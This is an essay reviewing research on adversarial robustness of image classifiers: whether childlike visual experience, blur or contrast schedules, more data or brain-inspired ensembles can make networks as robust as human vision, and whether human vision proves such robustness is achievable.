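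Adversarial training penalises a network for responding to small changes that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't directly correct a network that ignores changes that should. Tramèr and colleagues exposed this fault in a network with guaranteed robustness by redrawing digits by hand.

The training also doesn't directly teach networks about images far from the training pictures. Reznik and Sipper's four networks had learned to resist changes of up to 4/255 around ordinary photographs, and the generated images lay well outside that range. Engstrom and colleagues show that such training can have useful effects much farther away, but those effects are not the same as learning where people's categories end. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tests likeness to people on several separate measures because a network can do well on one and badly on another.

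Someone designing attacks on people can rely on a robust network more for choosing how to change a photograph than for predicting what people will see afterwards. Gaziv and colleagues used their best robust networks to push each picture towards a chosen animal with perturbations of norm 30, and people reported something other than the chosen animal 40% of the time.

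## Would human-like visual experience make networks as robust as people?

The most robust networks learned from adversarial images, which children don't grow up seeing. If people are robust anyway, the reason may be what they do see. A network usually learns from sharp, unrelated photographs. An infant sees a continuous stream of images, blurry at first, with many views of a few familiar things, and changes the view by moving around and handling objects. One hypothesis is that a network with this kind of experience would become as robust as a person.

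The main alternative explanation is that people's robustness comes from innate structure, such as the eye's uneven sampling or the wiring of the visual cortex. If so, an ordinary network would stay fragile even if it were trained on visual experience like a child's. The two explanations overlap because infants see poorly until their eyes and brains mature, so innate development shapes much of their early experience.

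### What infants see

Newborns typically have visual acuity below 20/600, according to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025). A newborn would have to be within 20 feet of something to see the detail that an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. Acuity improves to the adult level over the first few years.

Head-mounted cameras record what infants have in view. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) reports that before three months of age, faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet. Near the first birthday, that falls to about 6 minutes. At that age, other people's hands are often in view, and in over 85% of the images with hands, the hands are touching or moving an object. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (2024) estimates that infants see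 simple scenes with few edges for about 528 of the 720 hours they are awake in their first three months.

Children born with cataracts provide some evidence that early blur is useful. After treatment, they later have trouble judging how the features of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, propose instead that these children's vision is too sharp when they first begin to see, whereas a newborn's blurry vision forces the brain to combine information over larger areas. In the same study, networks recognised faces better when their training began with blurred ones. But the children also went without normal vision for a time, so their difficulties don't show which explanation is right. Their trouble with faces also doesn't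 show how they would respond to an adversarial attack.

### Why coping with noise isn't enough

Corruption robustness is accuracy on pictures damaged by things like noise, blur, fog or compression, where the damage doesn't depend on the network being tested. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on pictures with changes optimized to fool that network. A network can have much more of one than of the other.

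The effects of an attack's pixel changes on a network's score add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel out. If the score changes in proportion to small changes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the best attack shifts it about 388 times as much as random noise of the same ℓ2 norm typically does. A network that withstands random noise only up to a norm of 30 could therefore fail under an attack with a norm of about 0.08. If training halved the network's sensitivity, it would withstand twice as much noise, but an attack with a norm of about 0.15 would still fool it.

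Continuous video has a similar limitation. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that networks sometimes change their answers between consecutive video frames that look the same to people. It calculated that 99.9% of this brittleness fell outside the usual definition of adversarial examples. Training on video could teach a network to give neighbouring frames the same answer, but the training would cover changes that occur in nature. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly add patterns that natural images don't contain, so smooth video would do little to teach a network to ignore them.

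### Learning from a child's head camera

The best-known collection of infant video is SAYCam, which contains about 500 hours from three children aged 6 to 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports that the largest share, 221 hours, came from a child called S. If S was awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 2% of what the child saw in that time. A newer collection, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which used it to train networks that connect pictures with words. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) combined SAYCam with films and adults' head-camera video. Its four largest listed sources total about 1,290 hours, or three and a half months of waking life.

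Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained networks without labels on recordings from one child's perspective. Networks trained on moving video formed more accurate and more robust representations of objects than those trained on still images from the same recordings. This supports the idea that continuity helps, but the study did not compare the networks with people.

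Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, added an infant's visual limitations to recordings from child S. Over the first 30% of training, the pictures went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. Throughout training, the network also learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly. A ResNet trained this way classified 63.0% of new frames correctly, compared with 54.9% after standard training on the same video. Its normalized error score on corrupted frames was 77.1, down from 85.7. It relied slightly more on shape when shape and texture conflicted, but it recognised only 41% of black silhouettes, compared with 54% after standard training. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

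Cai and colleagues also trained networks on videos that circle around single objects, with about 4,500 objects and ten views of each. Changing colour, sharpness and continuity together reduced errors on corrupted pictures more than changing any one of them alone.

Their tests include corrupted pictures and silhouettes but no optimized attacks. Nobody seems to have published such attacks on any network trained on head-camera video, so the effect of such training on adversarial robustness is unknown. A poor result wouldn't rule out the hypothesis, because Cai and colleagues used only about 35,000 frames from child S, less than two hours of video, and robust learning may need far more data than ordinary learning. A head camera also doesn't follow the child's eyes, and a network trained on the recording can't reach for a toy and turn it over, so these experiments don't test the part of the hypothesis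 about feedback from action.

### Training with blurred pictures

Blurring a picture removes fine patterns, which are the ones that ordinary networks tend to rely on too much. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats f times per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

For stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, f is 0.5 cycles per pixel, so even a blur of one pixel leaves less than 1% of their contrast. A network can't learn to use such stripes from blurred pictures. But if it also trains on sharp pictures, which still contain the stripes, it may learn to use them to identify objects.

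In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight types of network on both sharp pictures and pictures with four levels of blur. The networks came to prefer coarser patterns and did better on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption, including several kinds of noise they hadn't been trained on. They did not improve on fog, snow or reduced contrast. Against a 15-step white-box attack at ℓ∞ 0.001, average accuracy rose only from 13.6% to 19.6%, and Jang and Tong acknowledge that the networks were still susceptible.

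In the same study, a network with feedback loops, a structural feature of the brain, gained no more from blur than a network without loops that had a similar number of processing steps. This is some evidence against one structural explanation, although the result mainly concerns image corruption and the loops were much simpler than the brain's.

Raj and Gandhi made training pictures very blurry at first and then gradually sharper, still mixing in some blurred ones. They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10, using projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 2/255.

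| Training method | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Blurred to sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Blending pairs of pictures | 4.4% | 19.0% | 68.0% |
| Blurring the network's internal signals | 5.8% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial training, blurred to sharp | 9.0% | 15.8% | 21.4% |

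Starting training with blurred pictures removed more than a quarter of the errors on corrupted pictures but barely affected the attack's success. Adding the blur schedule to adversarial training didn't help against the attack either. Blending pairs of pictures also reduced errors on corrupted pictures, but it made the attack more successful. Blurring the network's internal signals increased those errors and made the attack less successful. Even within one set of experiments, then, improving a network's handling of corrupted pictures doesn't reliably make it more resistant to attacks.

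The attack was probably not very strong, since it failed on almost half the pictures even against the ordinary network. Another ordinary network, described earlier, kept only 0.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at twice this budget. A stronger attack might reduce the small advantage from blur.

It isn't clear that the order of the pictures matters. When Raj and Gandhi blurred 20% of the pictures throughout training, the error on corrupted pictures was 18.0%, almost as low as with the gradual schedule. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, likewise found that mixing blurred and sharp pictures worked best and that going from blurred to sharp added little. But Cai and colleagues found that shuffling the stages in their schedules gave worse results than the natural order. If order doesn't matter, the useful blur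 might come from peripheral vision throughout life as easily as from blurry vision in infancy.

### Imitating 25 years of development

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, made a closer imitation of how sight matures. They combined measurements of people from birth to age 25 into a schedule for sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint patterns. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they split each training picture into patterns of different fineness and deleted those with a power below

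T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at age t (in months), and β and λ are constants. In the main version, a simulated newborn loses every pattern with less than about one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. This threshold then falls with age.

This training greatly increased the networks' reliance on shape. Lu and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 34% of the time, and one trained on the developmental schedule chose it 83% of the time. The second network was 4.3 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. Adults choose the shape about 96% of the time, and children aged 4 to 6 about 88%. The schedule also had a large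 effect on eight other types of network.

Contrast mattered more than blur for making networks rely on shape and resist attacks. This makes sense because adversarial perturbations are faint and often fine-grained, and the contrast threshold removes faint patterns of every size.

| Training and attack | Ordinary training | Blur or developmental training |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong, projected gradient descent, ℓ∞ 0.001 | 13.6% | 19.6% |
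| Jang and Tong, projected gradient descent, ℓ2 1 | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, one-step attack, 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| Lu and colleagues, projected gradient descent, 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

The improvement from 11% to 39% is substantial, but it was measured with changes of at most 0.001. That is a tenth of what the crocodile conjecture allows and about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The usual test for robust ImageNet networks allows changes of 4/255, nearly 16 times larger.

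These were white-box attacks. The blur and contrast limits applied only during training, so the tested network had no extra component for the attacker to work around. However, Lu and colleagues don't say how many steps their attack took, and neither study used a suite of different attacks such as AutoAttack. The scores are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also report better results against "black-box attacks", but these were three kinds of random noise. They weren't optimized using the network's outputs, so they measure corruption robustness. Compared with adversarial training, the developmental schedule took less than a quarter of the computing time and did better on random noise and most natural damage. But adversarial training did well against the white-box attacks, so the schedule is not a substitute for it there.

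The results also weaken the argument for the crocodile conjecture based on people's reliance on shape. The network trained by Lu and colleagues relied on shape almost as much as a young child does, yet it misclassified most pictures under attacks a tenth the size the conjecture allows. A network can evidently prefer shape to texture and still detect shape in a way that small changes disrupt. People may detect shape more reliably, but their preference for it doesn't show that they do.

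### Does seeing more pictures help?

People also see an enormous number of images, so networks may only need to see more. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy pictures, sketches and silhouettes, and reported that the networks had partly closed the gap. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human answers and found that no network's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

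Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were coloured masks, added objects, changes of colour or style, and common kinds of image corruption. None used a network's gradients to find a small perturbation, and Zimmerli and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

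On average, the share of correctly classified pictures that networks misclassified after these changes fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. But networks trained on more images also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, ten times more images reduced that share by only about 0.5 points, while making the network ten times larger reduced it by 12.5. The best network, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, far fewer than some of its rivals.

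The number of images is therefore unlikely to explain human robustness by itself. At the earlier estimate of 47 million glimpses a year, a child would need about 470 years to see 22 billion images. People become good at recognising damaged pictures with far less experience, so the kind of experience, the structure of the brain or both must matter.

Six people sorted masked pictures into ten classes with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time even when the mask was strongest, while the best networks failed on about 13% of the pictures that people recognised. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers chose this mask because it worked well against some of the networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 also came close to human accuracy after training on similar masks.

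Training on more natural images alone probably would not stop optimized attacks. CLIP networks have learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, yet the one Salvatore and colleagues examined still classified altered noise as a photograph of a bedroom. Larger networks and more data do improve adversarial training, but that training still includes attacked pictures.

### What result would support the hypothesis?

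A convincing experiment would train two copies of an ordinary network without attacked pictures, one on childlike visual experience and the other on the same number of unrelated photographs. The first copy would have to keep most of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and under attacks adapted to it, at a perturbation size where the second failed. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 62% accuracy on ImageNet when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, which is a reasonable first target. It would be harder to show that a network matched people, since nobody has measured human accuracy under a white-box attack.

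If networks with very different structures all became robust after training on human-like visual experience, that experience would be the likely explanation for people's robustness. If only networks with brain-like structure did, people's robustness would probably depend on both structure and experience.

None of the networks trained on blurred pictures or developmental schedules has come close to that target. Ganz and colleagues gave a network some robustness without adversarial training, but they did it by training the network's gradients directly, which childhood visual experience doesn't do.

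Random noise may be a more natural candidate for what the training lacks. Everything a child sees passes through noisy cells, and noise during training was the most useful part of Shah and Raj's retina-inspired method. Lu and Cai's schedules imitate the blur, colour and contrast of infant vision but not this noise, which would be easy to add.

Researchers could test whether early blur protects people without assuming that networks learn as children do. They could show the wormhole images, at several perturbation sizes, to people treated for cataracts and to people who had normal sight from birth. If early blur is protective, the cataract patients, who missed it, should be easier to mislead, after allowing for any remaining problems with their eyesight.

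## Does human vision show that robust artificial perception can be built?

Researchers thought a program could recognise objects long before any did so reliably, because brains recognise objects. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning might apply to adversarial attacks. If we knew that the human brain resists a certain class of attacks, that would prove that a similar mechanism is possible in machines.

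They put this as a conditional. To conclude from it that people can build robust artificial vision, we need three premises:

1. People resist every attack of some stated kind and size.
2. The mechanism that protects them would also work in a machine, under the conditions in which machines operate.
3. Engineers can find that mechanism, train a network to have it and afford the cost.

The first two would show only that a robust machine is possible in principle.

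### Are people robust?

Some researchers assert outright that human vision is robust. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of how neuroscience could make AI safer, write that primates and humans "are not sensitive to adversarial examples". Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, say more cautiously that humans seem to be robust, and count this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) acknowledges that extreme rotation or blur defeats human vision, but describes it as much more robust than any machine's.

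Others doubt that primate vision is robust and have tested it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, fitted a network to face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to design images meant to fool primates. The changes had ℓ2 norms of about 21 to 43, large enough for people to see easily. Guo and colleagues accept that primate object recognition may not be robust, as one possible explanation for the sensitive neurons they recorded.

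We can judge whether human vision is robust only for a stated limit on perturbation size. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 30 can change what people report seeing, as the wormhole images showed. Nobody has made a person see the wrong object within the crocodile conjecture's limit, although nobody has attacked a person with full knowledge of their visual system either.

The evidence best supports the claim that people resist small image changes designed to fool ordinary networks. This gives engineers little to aim for, because robust networks already have much of that resistance. The best ones keep about 62% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks at 4/255, and a transferred attack of the same size should do no more damage. Human vision would be a much stronger existence proof if it resisted every change within a given size limit, including changes designed with full knowledge of the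 brain, but nobody has been able to test this.

### Could engineers find the mechanism and afford it?

Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, learning one may require too much data, learning one may require too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Robust human vision would rule out the first reason, but not the other three.

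They argue that data is probably not the obstacle. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner could test every candidate against the worst possible changes to each training picture and keep the one that does best. The number of pictures this takes grows with the logarithm of N, so squaring N only doubles it. But nobody can test every candidate when N is astronomically large.

They also constructed a problem in which a robust solution exists but standard training can't find it efficiently. The two classes are far apart, but only along a few hidden directions, and the data along those directions closely resembles an ordinary bell curve. A separate, fragile feature makes the classes easy to tell apart when there is no attack.

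Even if the brain is robust, a robust system for object recognition could still be hard to find. Evolution may have done the hard part of the search over hundreds of millions of years, and the few resources an adult brain needs to run don't show how much searching it took to produce one.

Human vision would tell us more about the choice of training method. If people are robust, there must be a way to achieve robustness without adversarial training. A method that needs less computation would be valuable, since Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. They also showed that adversarial training itself could be made more efficient. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, they trained a network less than a third of its size that was about one percentage point more accurate under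 attack.

### What has copying the brain achieved?

If people have no adversarial examples, something about how they represent images is worth copying, but it is hard to know what. Some researchers avoid the question by training networks both to classify pictures and to imitate recorded neural activity.

Mineault and colleagues collected results from networks trained on brain data. One network learned to match 188 neurons in the IT cortex of macaques. Its accuracy under attack rose by 21% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 on the kind of pictures used for the recordings, and by 11% at 0.002 on a different kind. Another network learned from 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and improved by 22.5%, but on pictures with random noise rather than attacks. Most of these studies compared their networks only with ordinary ones, so they don't show that brain data adds anything to adversarial training.

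Mineault and colleagues simulated the most favourable case, in which the system to be copied is known to be robust. They used a small adversarially trained network in place of the brain. They then trained "student" networks on simple artificial signals, and trained some of the students to also match the robust network's internal responses to unattacked signals.

| Training method, with the smallest training set | Accuracy under attack |
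|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the robust network's internal responses | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Copying worked, but adversarial training worked better, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the copied responses, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Recordings from real neurons are noisy and cover a tiny part of the brain. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow", though they hope understanding how the brain forms its representations will inspire better algorithms.

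### The multi-scale ensemble

A second approach copies a principle of human vision instead of recordings. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts from the observation that a person never classifies a single frozen frame. Even when someone stares at a point, their eyes make involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, of roughly 2 to 100 minutes of arc. The centre of the eye can resolve about one minute of arc, so even the smallest jump shifts the image noticeably on the retina. The usual explanation is that these jumps stop the image from fading, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that they also make vision robust.

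Their defence has three parts:

1. It makes copies of a picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them all to the original size, and gives each its own random noise, shift, contrast and colour change. The network classifies the whole stack at once.
2. It takes a separate prediction from many of the network's layers. An attack that makes the final layer answer "car" for a picture of a dog often leaves the middle layers still favouring "dog".
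3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. After adjusting the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, the rule gives each class its third-highest score from any layer, or a similar middling one.

The third part resembles an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If an attacker makes one layer's score for "car" enormous, the average over the layers may favour "car", but the third-highest score may not change.

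Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard AutoAttack suite at ℓ∞ 8/255, without adversarial training. A little adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. When they followed the network's gradient, the pictures changed in ways people could recognise. They took this as a good sign because of what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

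Zhang and colleagues' adapted attacks reduced the defence's accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. CrossMax itself was masking the gradient. To check whether the original evaluation could have found the problem, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. They then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time.

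These results count against the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, because the network had recognisable gradients but very little robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had recognisable gradients and very little robustness. But they tested only 100 pictures from each collection and used networks trained with the publicly released code. They couldn't test the larger, adversarially trained versions behind the highest reported scores.

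Fort replied in January 2025 with *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, which documented the bug in the first version of the attack. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left a stronger version of the defence with just over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is preliminary and less than half of what the best adversarially trained networks achieve.

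Fort also argued that some of the defence's failures shouldn't count as failures, citing the house and the sea, which people misread in the same way as the network. But two pictures are too few to tell how common this is. Zhang and colleagues examined their own successful attacks and found recognisable changes in some pictures but not in others, so shared human error explains only part of the defence's low score.

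A network that receives several blurred, jittered copies of a picture only crudely imitates an eye. Its failure shows only that those features aren't enough to make a network robust, so none of this is evidence about whether people are robust.

### What if human weaknesses are only out of reach?

Suppose instead that people do have adversarial examples, but we can't find them because brains are hard to attack. The second premise then fails, because that difficulty is what protects people. An engineer would have to make a product equally hard to attack, even though its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, fit in a file that anyone can copy.

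| What may protect a person | Could a deployed network have the same protection? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the brain's connections | Only until someone steals or publishes the weights |
| Answers vary at random | Yes, but an attacker can average over many queries |
| People answer slowly and get tired | The operator can limit queries, but not to a stolen copy |
| People remember earlier pictures | The operator can watch for long runs of similar pictures, but an attacker can reset a stolen copy after each one |
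| Each brain is different | Only if the operator trains many different networks |

A company that keeps its weights secret and monitors its users could have most of these protections for a while. People who deploy a network that anyone can download can still add noise, but they have almost none of the other protections, because an attacker can study the network with exact gradients for as long as they like before approaching the real target.

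Differences between individuals could offer some protection even if a network's weights leak. If a million cameras run the same network, an image that fools one will generally fool them all. If each camera had its own separately trained network and the attack transferred to 20% of them, it would fool about 200,000. Separate training limits the damage from one attack, but it doesn't protect a camera whose weights the attacker has.

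An operator could also make several different networks vote. In *Multi-attacks* (2023), a single perturbation had to fool a group of small networks on as many of 128 pictures as possible. It worked on fewer pictures as more independently trained networks were added to the group. But an attacker who knows the group can attack all its members at once. Philippon and Gagné report in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) that most defences based on groups of networks remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. They got better results by giving each member a different way of dividing up the classes, and better still by adding adversarial training.

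It isn't clear that their differences protect people either. On the images that Reznik and Sipper generated, two robust networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people. The contrast is exaggerated because the images were designed to make such networks disagree. Still, people evidently have a lot in common, and the wormhole images misled many viewers without being tailored to any of them. Any protection from individual differences would have to apply to finer weaknesses. Reznik and Sipper cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person may have such weaknesses, hidden because experimenters can't easily target one observer.

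A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether a classifier could be protected in the same way, so that adversarial examples exist but no feasible attack can find them. The paper contributes formal definitions but no working classifier for photographs. Such a classifier would be the artificial counterpart of a brain whose weaknesses exist but can't feasibly be found, and it could stay protected even if its weights leaked.

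Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if brains can be fooled, security researchers should perhaps spend less effort on making networks robust and more on designing systems that stay secure despite having insecure parts. A car might check its camera's readings against a map and radar, for example. People would then be an existence proof that fallible vision can be good enough in a world where attacking it is difficult.

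### What if people fail only at larger budgets?

If this hypothesis is right, human vision proves that robustness is possible for perturbations up to some size, but gives no reason to expect it for larger ones. Robust networks may already be fairly close to human vision, judging by the twofold gap in the wormhole experiments and the sensitivity of single neurons in the IT cortex.

Those comparisons concern small changes to photographs. Reznik and Sipper's images suggest that a network could resist such changes as well as people do and still put the borders between categories in different places.

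The usual target would also need restating, because even a network as robust as a human would be marked wrong on pictures that no longer show the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing those pictures from the test and urge researchers to design attacks that can't produce such pictures.

Removing pictures is a temporary fix, because the 727 pictures they rejected came from an attack on their own network. An attack on another network would spoil different ones, so people would have to judge the pictures again for each new network. An attack that never spoils a picture would need a measure of what people see, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such a measure is about as hard to build as the classifier itself.

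A better target is for a network's answer to change when, and only when, an unhurried person's answer would. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum post about adversarial examples, describes half of this target, which is that a change that alters the network's answer should also alter a person's. The other half is needed to catch networks that keep giving the same answer after an image has changed enough that a person would no longer see the original object. This target suits only tasks in which human judgment is the right standard.

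### Do researchers think robustness is achievable?

The most pessimistic answer comes from a theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021). For any classifier of n by n pictures, an ℓ2 change proportional to √n is enough to alter the label of nearly every picture in all classes but one, so the change per pixel shrinks as pictures get larger. But as in the earlier theorems about evenly filled spaces, "nearly every picture" means nearly every possible arrangement of pixels, so the result has little bearing on photographs.

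In 2018, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training could make networks fully robust. Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", regions where they give wrong answers, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them all. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly requires a larger network than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts the exchange and cites the wormhole images as a clue that Christiano may be right, because attacks on robust networks had begun to work on people too.

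Later evidence gives both Christiano and Yudkowsky some support. Adversarial training does work better with larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of what it would take to reach human-level robustness makes Yudkowsky's doubts about computing power look reasonable for this method.

Game-playing programs far better than any human are still highly vulnerable to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses this to argue against an assumption it describes as common among safety researchers, that systems will become robust on their own as they become more capable. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presents the field's history as a cautionary tale.

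In the corrected 2025 version of their study, Zhang and colleagues write that careful use of known attacks is now enough to break a new defence. They recognise adversarial training, mathematical certification and randomized smoothing as three approaches that have held up. In a reply from the same year, Fort puts more of the blame on how researchers measure robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least" that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. They think the problem can be solved only if networks' categories become as narrow as people's. Reznik and Sipper, also writing in 2026, expect that better scores on the standard robustness tests alone won't bring networks' categories closer to people's. They suggest trying classifiers that learn what each kind of object looks like, instead of only how to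 tell the kinds apart. Image generators used as such classifiers have relied on shape much as people do and made similar mistakes, but nobody has yet tested whether their category borders match people's across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
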